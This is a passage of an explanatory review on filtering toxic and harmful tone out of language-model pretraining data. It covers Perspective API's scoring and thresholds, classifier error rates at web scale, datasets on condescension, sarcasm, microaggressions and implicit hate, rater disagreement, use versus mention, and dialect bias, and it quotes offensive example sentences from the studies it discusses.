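| How the sentence describes them | Score |
|---|---|
| "very nice" | 0.0003 |
| "very bad" | 0.3588 |
| "shamelessly bad" | 0.6120 |
| "f*cking bad" | 0.9836 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter passes the first two sentences and flags the others. The second and fourth make much the same accusation, and the swear word accounts for most of the difference in score. The filter works on one sentence at a time, so it has no information about who "those people" are or whether the writer is quoting someone else.

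Because speed was a main concern, the team built a smaller version with four layers instead of twelve. They trained it first to imitate a larger model and then on the classification task. On a four-core processor, the small version takes 9.4 milliseconds per sentence and the full-size version takes 63.7. For a billion pages of 20 sentences each, one such processor would need about 6 years with the small version and 40 with the full-size one. A thousand processors would need about two days with the small version and two weeks with the full-size one.

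A transformer can still reproduce the errors of a word list if the list was used to label its training data. For languages with few labelled examples, Tillmann and colleagues collected sentences from the web and automatically labelled them as abusive if they contained a term from a list of toxic words, and as clean if they didn't. They trained a multilingual classifier partly on these labels and ran it over hundreds of millions of sentences. Human annotators then checked a sample of the highest-scoring sentences and removed the false alarms. This check can't recover abuse that the classifier scored low because it contained no listed word. For Japanese, the team also machine-translated labelled English sentences and kept the English labels, although translation can make a phrase milder or harsher.

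*Apertus* reduced computation in another way, by training only a small two-layer network for each language. An existing multilingual transformer, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each document into a list of numbers, which the network for that language converts into a toxicity score. Because toxic examples were scarce, *Apertus* labelled a training text toxic if it scored above zero on any of five kinds of abuse or bias. A mildly biased remark therefore got the same label as a violent threat.

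### Large models as teachers

A large language model can apply a written definition, even one that depends on whether a page reports a hateful act or praises it. Running one over a whole crawl usually costs too much, so developers can use its labels to train a small classifier, as the Microsoft team did with HarmFormer.

The sample that the large model labels can be small. HarmFormer's sample, for example, would be one in every 4,000 pages of a billion-page crawl. Developers can include extra examples of rare harms so that the small model has enough to learn from. To change the definition later, developers rewrite the prompt and have the large model label the sample again, which costs much less than hiring people to do it.

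The small model learns the large one's mistakes along with its judgments, and usually loses some of the finer distinctions because it has far fewer parameters.

The teacher can also be another classifier. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a transformer on 320,000 of Jigsaw's labelled comments to reproduce Perspective API's scores on web pages, then tested how closely the two sets of scores correlated on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. A high correlation shows that the transformer scores pages much as Perspective does, but not that either scores them correctly.

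### Perspective API

Perspective became the standard for measuring toxicity partly because it was free and fast. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 29 of which used it to filter training data.

A program sends Perspective a comment and receives a number between 0 and 1. According to ModsysML, a software project whose site reproduces much of Jigsaw's documentation, Jigsaw trained the models that produce this number on millions of comments from sources such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. Three to ten paid raters judged each comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6.

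The score therefore doesn't measure severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises as one should score higher than a cruel remark that divides the raters. The documentation suggests that a score of 0.9 means nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher proportion than in any real collection of text.

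The effect can be large. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of toxicity in that balanced dataset, or odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where only 1 percent of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same comment fall to 9 to 99, or about an 8 percent chance of being toxic.

Swearing sharply raises Perspective's toxicity score. Surge AI, a company that sells labelled data, ran Perspective on real posts containing profanity. Perspective scored 87 percent of the toxic posts above 0.9, but also 61 percent of the harmless ones. "Fuck dude, nurses are the shit", which is praise, scored 0.9862. Perspective's separate score for severe toxicity is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of an affectionate message with a swear word. The standard score flags it at the default setting, but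 the severe score doesn't.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scores only the first 501 characters of its input, roughly 80 or 90 words, and that the published documentation doesn't mention this limit. If a developer submitted the nurses' 600-word thread in one piece, the score would reflect the opening question and perhaps the first congratulations, but not any abuse further down.

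The advice on thresholds depends on the use. According to the copy on ModsysML's site, a forum with few moderators might hold comments that score 0.9 or more for a person to check. For filtering data, Jigsaw recommends 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. It also warns against fully automated moderation, since people need to be able to catch mistakes. A pretraining filter has to be almost fully automatic, because nobody can review millions of deleted pages.

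Longpre and colleagues measured how much data different thresholds would remove from a version of C4 without the word blocklist. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2 percent of the data, 0.9 removed 5 percent, 0.7 removed 14 percent, 0.5 removed 24 percent and 0.3 removed 39 percent. Two developers could both stay within the range of 0.3 to 0.9 that the paper cites from the documentation, and one could still delete nearly eight times as much as the other.

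The same threshold can give different results at different times, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of prompts labeled toxic by 49 percent.

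Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 and stopped accepting new requests for access in February. It has named no official successor and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives and found drawbacks in each. Detoxify is open and anyone can keep a copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's comment data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, which would repeat the problem of silent retraining. Guardrail models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a prompt, so each user has to write and record one. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to allow comparison with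 older research.

### Removing a sentence or a whole document

After scoring the text, a filter can delete only the offending sentence, as in Dolma, or the whole document, as in C4. Tillmann and colleagues suggest discarding a document when a certain percentage of its sentences score above a threshold.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sentences, at random. The table shows what happens to harmless pages of different lengths under each rule.

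| Length of page | Deleted if one flagged sentence is enough | Deleted if 10% of sentences must be flagged | Average loss if only flagged sentences go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 10% of pages | 10% of pages | 0.1 sentences |
| 100 sentences | 63% of pages | Almost none | 1 sentence |
| 500 sentences | 99% of pages | Almost none | 5 sentences |

A filter that removes every document with at least one flagged sentence will delete nearly every long document, even if its classifier wrongly flags only 1 harmless sentence in 100. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted documents as toxic by the same rule and found that 5.75 percent of C4 was toxic, while a dictionary of offensive terms found toxic language in only 0.01 percent. The study suggests that the classifier caught subtleties that C4's word list had missed. The rule could also explain much of the gap, because a false-alarm rate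 of 0.3 percent per sentence would flag about 6 percent of harmless 20-sentence pages.

A percentage rule helps keep long documents in the data, but it also keeps their harmful parts. It keeps a 500-sentence discussion with twenty vicious sentences, because they make up only 4 percent of it, but removes a ten-sentence page with one insult.

Deleting single sentences avoids both problems but can remove context that the remaining text needs. If the filter removes the slur from the nurses' thread, the next reply may still object to it, and the model trains on an objection whose target is missing. Similarly, an essay that quotes an insult to answer it is left with an answer to a missing quotation. The method works best when the offending part is separate from the rest, such as an obscene advertisement at the foot of a recipe. It does little for a page whose hostility is spread across many low-scoring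 sentences.

Soldaini and colleagues combined the approaches for personal data. They masked email addresses, phone numbers and similar details on web pages that contained up to five of them, and deleted pages that contained more. Filters can also work on single tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

### What small error rates do to a billion pages

If 1 percent of a crawl of one billion pages is harmful, the crawl contains 10 million harmful pages and 990 million harmless ones. A filter with a recall of 90 percent would remove 9 million of the harmful pages and miss 1 million. If its false-positive rate is 2 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless pages, it would also remove 19.8 million harmless pages. About 31 percent of the 28.8 million pages removed would be harmful.

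In general, if a share *h* of the pages is harmful, the filter's recall is *R* and its false-positive rate is *F*, then

precision = *hR* / (*hR* + (1 − *h*)*F*)

Precision depends on *h*, the share of pages that are harmful, as much as on the quality of the filter. With the same *R* and *F*, precision is 98 percent on a test set where half the pages are harmful and about 4 percent on a crawl where one page in a thousand is harmful. A developer who reports only the result from a balanced test set can make a filter look far more precise than it will be on the web.

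Here are four settings of an imaginary classifier on the same billion pages, from the lowest threshold to the highest:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful pages removed | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8% | 9.7 million | 0.3 million | 79.2 million | 11% |
| 90% | 2% | 9 million | 1 million | 19.8 million | 31% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 7 million | 3 million | 4 million | 64% |
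| 40% | 0.05% | 4 million | 6 million | 0.5 million | 89% |

Lowering the threshold from the third setting to the second removes 2 million more harmful pages and about 16 million more harmless ones, or about 8 harmless pages for each harmful one. Lowering it again to the first setting removes about 85 harmless pages for each additional harmful one.

A precision of 31 percent may still be acceptable, because the second setting deletes only 2 percent of the harmless text and cuts the share of harmful pages in what remains from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. A developer with plenty of data would hardly notice the loss if the errors were random. But errors tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of writing, so a filter that deletes 2 percent of harmless text overall could delete half the pages on some subject.

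A second filter that uses more compute can recover some of the harmless pages. If it examines only the 28.8 million flagged pages and confirms 90 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones, the developer deletes 8.1 million harmful pages and about 2 million harmless ones. Precision rises to 80 percent, and the second filter has processed less than 3 percent of the crawl. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, and the gain is smaller if swearing causes both to misclassify the same pages.

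*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, uses a similar arrangement with two thresholds. In its example settings, a text passes if its highest Detoxify score is below 0.1 and fails if it is above 0.5, and a large language model can judge the cases in between. For clinical, legal or social-science text, the documentation recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 so that fewer harmless discussions of sensitive subjects go to the large model. Using the large model only for intermediate scores saves money, but the classifier's extreme scores can be wrong. The harmless complaint about a "stupid essay" would fail without review by the large model if Detoxify scored it as high as its makers report.

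## Why is harmful tone so hard to define and detect automatically?

A classifier that flags a complaint about a "stupid essay" misreads a sentence whose meaning is clear. Tone is harder to judge because the words alone may not determine it. The post in the nurses' thread about "people like you" and long words is contemptuous coming from a stranger, but between two friends who have just failed the same exam, it may be a joke that both enjoy. A crawler saves only what the writers happened to reveal about their relationship in the text.

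*TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) describes condescension as a clash of assumptions in which the speaker presumes a higher status than the listener's and the listener rejects this. The same friendly remark can therefore be acceptable between friends but offensive when a customer makes it to a shop assistant. Condescension need not be negative and can even include insincere praise. A filter that scores the sentence alone has no information about what the speaker and listener assume about their relative status.

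Transcripts of speech also lose the speaker's tone of voice. *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors* (2025) looks for small positive and negative signals between colleagues in space crews' conversations, and notes that the task is harder without the audio.

### Condescension

Wang and Potts looked for condescension in comments that someone had complained about. They searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 for replies that used a word related to condescension and also quoted the comment they were answering. This gave 66,000 pairs of comments and replies. Crowdworkers labelled 4,992 of the pairs and judged 65 percent of those to be cases of condescension. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. Because the method relies on complaints, it can't find condescension that nobody challenged.

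Wang and Potts then trained BERT on these examples and tested it with 20 harmless comments for every condescending one. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for condescending and harmless comments, was 0.65 when it received only the quoted words and 0.68 when it also received the earlier part of the comment. A program that labeled every comment harmless would have scored 0.49. Context helped less than one might expect from the theory, but the added context was only a few more sentences by the same writer, with nothing about how the two people knew each other. When Wang and Potts ran the model on 14 Reddit communities, it found the highest rate of condescension in one called "funny". They suspect that the model was confusing condescension with irony.

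*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) uses nearly the same name for something different, the way newspapers write about refugees, homeless people and other vulnerable groups. Such writing is usually well meant. "They also have the right to love" is patronising by the paper's definition, because the writer speaks as if granting a right that was never theirs to give. Two experts labelled 10,637 paragraphs from 20 countries as patronising, borderline or neither. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41, rising to 0.61 when paragraphs that either expert called borderline were excluded. A third expert settled the outright contradictions, and 995 paragraphs were finally classed as patronising.

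The best model, RoBERTa, found patronising paragraphs with a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 69 percent. It did well when words such as "us", "they" and "help" signalled condescension. It did badly on the category "the poorer, the merrier", the idea that hardship makes people wiser or happier, although the experts agreed on this category more than on any other. The dataset had only 64 examples of it, which gave the model little to learn from. The model also wrongly flagged the line "Selective kindness: In Europe, some refugees are more equal than others", which criticises unfair treatment.

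These scores imply that the model wrongly flags about 2.6 percent of harmless paragraphs. If 1 percent of the paragraphs in a crawl were patronising, only about a fifth of the paragraphs the model removed would actually be patronising.

The definition causes as many problems as the errors. A filter trained on this dataset would learn to delete charity appeals such as "You can make a difference in their lives", which counts as patronising, but not open insults, which the definition excludes. The Reddit examples have no rule excluding open insults. *PclGPT* (2024), which tuned a large language model to detect condescension in English and Chinese, used both datasets for training but first removed Reddit pairs that matched a dictionary of offensive words.

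### Sarcasm

*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore et al., 2020) describes the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, which contains 44,355 reader comments of up to 250 characters from the website of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Without any information about the article or the surrounding comments, crowdworkers judged whether each comment had a place in a healthy conversation, and whether it was hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or an unfair generalisation. They marked 4.3 percent as sarcastic and 7.5 percent as unhealthy.

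*Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021) gives an example of quiet mockery: "Because it drives you crazy, old lady. Toodooloo..." The comment contains no words that a word list would catch. But sarcasm can also be good-humoured or make a fair point. In trial runs, crowdworkers tended to label any joke as sarcastic, so Price and colleagues mixed test comments in with the real ones to screen out people who kept doing this.

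The finished labels show little connection between sarcasm and harm. Among comments with at least one of the six attributes, the sarcastic ones were slightly less likely than the rest to have any of the others. This is partly an artefact, because a sarcastic comment doesn't need a second attribute to be in the group. But sarcasm also had little to do with whether raters labelled a comment unhealthy, condescending or dismissive. A filter that removed sarcasm from newspaper comments would mostly delete remarks that these raters were content to leave in the conversation.

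### Microaggressions

Microaggressions express prejudice towards a marginalised group, often unconsciously. A standard example is "But where are you from, originally?", which people also ask out of curiosity. For *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,934 accounts from a website where people describe such incidents. Three annotators sorted 200 of them into four broad themes, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.46. A simple classifier trained on their labels identified the themes with an F1 of only 0.44.

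Perspective API gave remarks of this kind low toxicity scores, such as 0.07 for "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" and 0.12 for "For a female, you've got backbone." A developer who lowered the threshold from the recommended 0.9 far enough to catch both sentences would also filter out a large part of the web.

Victims' reports are a biased sample because people remember and retell some incidents more than others, so Breitfeller and colleagues also looked for microaggressions in ordinary Reddit conversations. Crowdworkers rated how offensive they found a reply on a seven-point scale. The team then trained a classifier to find replies that men rated differently from women and non-binary people, and had raters judge the next batch of posts it picked out. This method found microaggressions that a search for offensive posts would have missed. It relies on differences between groups,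 which a single average score would have hidden.

### Implicit hate and veiled threats

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group. The researchers collected tweets from 2015 to 2017 by prominent American hate groups and their followers, and removed those with slurs or swear words, so that a list of such words would not catch the rest. One of their examples is "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist."

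In one study, three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on only 46 percent of the tweets. The majority labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. When crowdworkers tried to sort these into six kinds, such as incitement and claims of inferiority, they agreed less than 30 percent of the time. Three research assistants did better after seven rounds of practice, with a kappa of about 0.6.

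The best model trained on the data had an F1 of 0.70 for implicit hate, compared with 0.55 for Perspective. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed. Some used coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around names. Others depended on an unstated link between two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white."

Threats and intimidation, one of the six kinds, is the closest that any of these datasets comes to covering veiled threats. Only 57 of the 4,153 tweets that the assistants first sorted were of this kind. The team raised the number to 666 by adding examples from other datasets and tweets that a classifier had picked out as likely threats. The final model missed 5.5 percent of the threats, compared with 36 percent of the incitement. However, the three kinds with the lowest miss rates are the three that the team had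 enlarged in this way, and ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that examples chosen by a classifier may be easier. The threats are also aimed at whole groups, as in "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." A private threat can be much harder to recognise because its meaning can depend on the speaker, as with "I know which bus your daughter takes", which is alarming from a stranger but useful from a babysitter.

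Real examples of harmful tone are scarce, so some researchers generate them. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a set of 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, written by a language model. Each group has similar numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, so a classifier can't succeed by treating any mention of a group as hateful. People mistook 90.5 percent of a sample of the generated sentences for human writing. Training existing classifiers on the set improved their performance on three collections of human-written text.

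### Whose judgement becomes the label

All these datasets combine several raters' opinions into one label, and those opinions depend on who the raters are. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were racist without using a slur, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans.

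Raters who agreed more with statements from a standard scale of racist beliefs found the racist posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so beliefs on this scale account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Raters who thought hate speech does real harm found the posts more offensive (0.45). The rater's race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave the racist posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59.

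Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals towards the racist posts but somewhat stricter about swear words, and people with traditional values were stricter still about swearing. A developer can't correct for this by adjusting each rater's scores for general harshness, because the same person may be harsh about one kind of text and mild about another. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The link between racist beliefs and leniency towards racist posts appeared again, but some of the other associations did not.

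The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with the racism ratings of these 173 people. On racist posts, the correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores were a poor guide to how either group rated subtle racism.

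Most datasets use three to five raters per item, too few to show whether a disagreement reflects a divided public or one careless rater. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgments from 104 Americans on each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The questions covered insults, misinformation and political bias, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". About 60 percent of the verdicts were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

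The company's own safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30 percent of all conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Random mistakes would be unlikely to fall so heavily on one side, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard.

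*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints an item from a larger companion dataset with raters in the United States and India. In the item, a user has assured a chatbot that everything is fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The reply could be tactful or sulky, and giving the raters more instructions would not settle which.

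### What an average hides

Suppose that 40 percent of people would find a certain remark contemptuous. If three raters chosen at random vote on it, the chance that at least two of them object is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

About a third of such remarks are therefore labeled toxic in the training data and two thirds harmless, although the public is just as divided over one group as the other. A classifier trained on the majority votes learns from contradictory labels, and the data doesn't show that these were close calls.

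One remedy is to keep the share of raters who objected, as Jigsaw did for Perspective. If that share is *q* and the classifier's output is *p*, training can minimise

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The output then estimates how many people would object, and a remark that splits the public gets a score in the middle. But a share of 0.2 can mean a fifth of everybody, or it can mean every member of a group that makes up a fifth of the raters, and a developer may want to treat those two cases very differently. Aroyo and colleagues therefore publish each vote along with the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. They also point to earlier work in which one network learned to predict each rater's vote separately, and did better at detecting hate speech as a result.

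Keeping every rater's label also keeps the mistaken and careless ones. One of Price and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled a comment calling someone "an ignorant" arsehole as not needlessly hostile, which is a mistake rather than a difference of opinion. Aroyo and colleagues had to drop 19 of their original 123 raters for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating.

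A filter has to keep or delete each text, so someone must decide whose objection is enough to delete it. Some dataset makers choose openly. *Annotators with Attitudes* mentions datasets whose makers deliberately recruited liberal raters, and suggests including speakers of African American English when the posts are in that dialect. Other choices are easy to overlook. Price and colleagues weighted each rater's votes by their accuracy on test comments and excluded anyone who scored below 78 percent. The team had set the correct answers in advance, so raters who saw condescension where the team did not had less influence, or none. The team limited this effect by testing only on clear cases.

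### From short comments to books and court records

The texts in these datasets are short: tweets, newspaper comments, single paragraphs, and Reddit quotations with a median length of 18 words. Pretraining filters apply classifiers trained on similar material to text from across the web. Even a small change in the kind of text can make a classifier less accurate. On the tweets that ElSherief and colleagues collected, Perspective scored nine points of F1 lower than a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases and was trained on other tweets from the same collection.

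Longer texts pose problems that short comments rarely do. A character in a novel may speak with contempt for pages while the narrator plainly disapproves, and a classifier that scores one sentence at a time detects the contempt but misses the disapproval. A court record can quote a threat word for word because the threat is the offence being tried.

Many words in old texts have since changed meaning. "Idiot" and "retarded" were once clinical terms, and in Jane Austen's day "condescension" was a compliment that meant graciousness towards people of lower rank. A filter trained on modern insults would probably flag an old medical textbook and miss politely worded snobbery. Filters also become outdated. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) notes that new words and coded expressions keep appearing in online hate. A classifier trained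 on tweets from 2015 to 2017 has no examples of expressions that appeared later.

Other languages convey tone through distinctions that English lacks. A German speaker can insult a stranger by saying "du" instead of the formal "Sie", but both become "you" in English. A dataset translated from English can't supply examples of this. *PclGPT* instead collected and labelled posts from Chinese social media for its Chinese data, which costs more than translation but preserves how Chinese speakers talk down to each other.

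### Quoting an insult in order to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a classmate a slur uses the word, while someone who repeats it when reporting the incident to a moderator mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can tell the difference. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that argued against them, and checked that each reply repeated some of the original wording. The longest run of words they shared averaged 3.4 words. Online, such replies often lack quotation marks.

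The table shows how several systems did on the hate speech pairs. An ideal system would have zero in both columns.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on *ToxiGen* | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are about 5 to 10 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The *ToxiGen* classifier was wrong about half the time overall, although training on the *ToxiGen* dataset had helped on other datasets.

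When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a reply was using or mentioning hateful words, it mistook mention for use in 20 percent of cases. These mistakes carried over into its detection of harmful content. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the replies where it had confused use and mention, and 5 percent of the rest. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

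A filter can make the same mistake with accounts of microaggressions. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* distinguishes posts that commit a microaggression from posts that recount one. Nearly all of the 2,934 reports that Breitfeller and colleagues gathered recount one, and a filter sensitive enough to recognise the remarks in these reports could easily delete the testimony of the people who heard those remarks.

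### Large models with a written policy

It is reasonable to expect a large model with a written policy to solve most of the problem of telling use from mention. GPT-4 was already the best system in the table, and today's models are far more capable, so they probably confuse the two less often.

There is less evidence about detecting subtle tone. The Microsoft team's careful prompt, which missed 39 percent of the pages promoting hate or violence, was tested on whole pages, many of them much cruder than a sly remark. *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025) includes a test on microaggressions in workplace emails. It combines a large model with the Elo system, which ranks chess players from the results of their games, and compares this with simply prompting a model. The original 1,000 emails contained no microaggressions, so the researchers generated some and had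 them checked by two raters who didn't know they were generated. Generated examples may be more clear-cut than what colleagues really write to each other, so a high score on them would be weak evidence that the method works on real office email.

Models can also be inconsistent, which is a separate problem from inaccuracy. Gligorić and colleagues ran the GPT models at the default setting, which picks each answer partly at random, so a borderline text could get a different verdict on a second run. A developer can turn this randomness off, but the text is still borderline even if the model always gives it the same verdict. Different models also disagree with each other. In the 2026 audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, agreement between pairs of guardrail models, each with its own written list of harms, ranged from a kappa of 0.30 to 0.60.

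Low agreement of this sort combines model errors with differences in definition, and the two need different remedies. If a model labels a rebuttal of a racist claim as racist, nearly everyone who reads the exchange will call that a mistake, and a better model or prompt can fix it. If a model passes a charity appeal that Pérez-Almendros and colleagues' experts would call patronising, it may have interpreted the appeal correctly but applied a different definition, which a more capable model would not fix. A model that always matched the safety experts in Aroyo and colleagues' study would still be marked wrong on 34 percent of the conversations if a developer tested it against the crowd's ratings.

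Price and colleagues found that giving crowdworkers fuller and more precise definitions of each attribute did not reliably produce more agreement or better labels. Short explanations that left room for the workers' own understanding of the words worked best. A model may follow a detailed policy more closely than a crowdworker would, but its labels then reflect the views of whoever wrote the policy. Others can at least read a written policy and object to it, whereas with a dataset of majority votes they would first have to find out who the raters were.

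Neither remedy helps in some cases. If the page doesn't say whether the two student nurses are friends, no policy will let a model determine it. The developer can only decide in advance how to treat remarks that might be jokes, and accept that the rule will sometimes delete a joke or keep an insult.

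## Whose writing is removed by mistake?

A filter's mistakes tend to affect some groups of people more than others. It may remove text written by members of a group, for example by misclassifying their dialect as abuse, or text that mentions the group, whoever wrote it. Most studies measure only one of these, and a high removal rate doesn't by itself prove that the filter is wrong.

### Dialect and the C4 blocklist

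In their study of C4, Dodge and colleagues also examined the roughly 30 million pages that the blocklist had removed. Web pages seldom state the author's ethnicity, so the team estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The model gives the probability that a text is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else, and the team assigned each page to the most likely category. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of the Hispanic-aligned pages, but only 6.2 percent of the White-aligned ones.

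The team also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

To see which groups the removed pages mentioned, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term. For each one they computed the pointwise mutual information,

log [ *p*(*m*, *r*) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*r*)) ]

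where *m* means that a page mentions the term and *r* that the blocklist removes the page. The result is zero if mention and removal are unrelated, and positive if they coincide more often than chance would predict. It was highest for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual".

The dialect figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on a statistical model's labels. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics read texts from C4 that the same model had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. Some of the "African American English"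 that the blocklist removed was therefore probably not anyone's ordinary writing.

The blocklist did change the mix of dialect features that remained. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature in the unfiltered pages but was much rarer after filtering. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters, which judge language, toxicity or quality, on a lightly filtered crawl. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. This test used only pages with a dialect probability of at least 0.8. In C4, their readers had recognised the dialect least often in that range, so the result may partly reflect pages about rap music.

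### Harmless tweets that classifiers flag

A classifier can learn a similar bias from the people who label its training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In one, whose makers found its 25,000 tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, the correlation between a tweet's probability of being in African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42. In the other, which contained 100,000 tweets, the correlation between that probability and the label "abusive" was 0.35.

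The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of the African American English tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the equivalent White-aligned tweets. The second wrongly labelled 26.0 percent of African American English tweets and 4.5 percent of White-aligned tweets as abusive. These error rates are measured against the raters' labels, so the true gap could be larger if the raters had themselves mistaken harmless tweets for offensive ones.

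The 46.3 percent doesn't apply to everyday conversation, because the search for hate-speech terms had brought in unusual tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on a more ordinary set of 56 million tweets, and both flagged African American English about twice as often as White-aligned English. In another set, from users who had stated their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in all five Twitter datasets tested.

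Perspective made similar mistakes at the time. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English.

Filters for image-generator prompts seem to have learned to associate particular dialects with harm. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether these filters do badly on any text that differs from their training data. Adding typing errors to the prompts hardly affected the filters' accuracy, but rewriting the prompts in dialects such as African American English affected it considerably. Rewriting them in Indian English, which also departs from standard grammar, made almost no difference.

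Similar errors occur with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as terms of pride or affection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses a 2021 test with sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Four hate speech detectors correctly classified only 18 to 40 percent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the detectors' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

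### Models adjusted to avoid toxic language

Biased labels can also affect a model that developers adjust with them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of reducing toxic output from GPT-2. One trained the model further on comments that raters had labelled harmless. Two others steered its word choices during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

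The team measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the *i*th of *N* tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>* )

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

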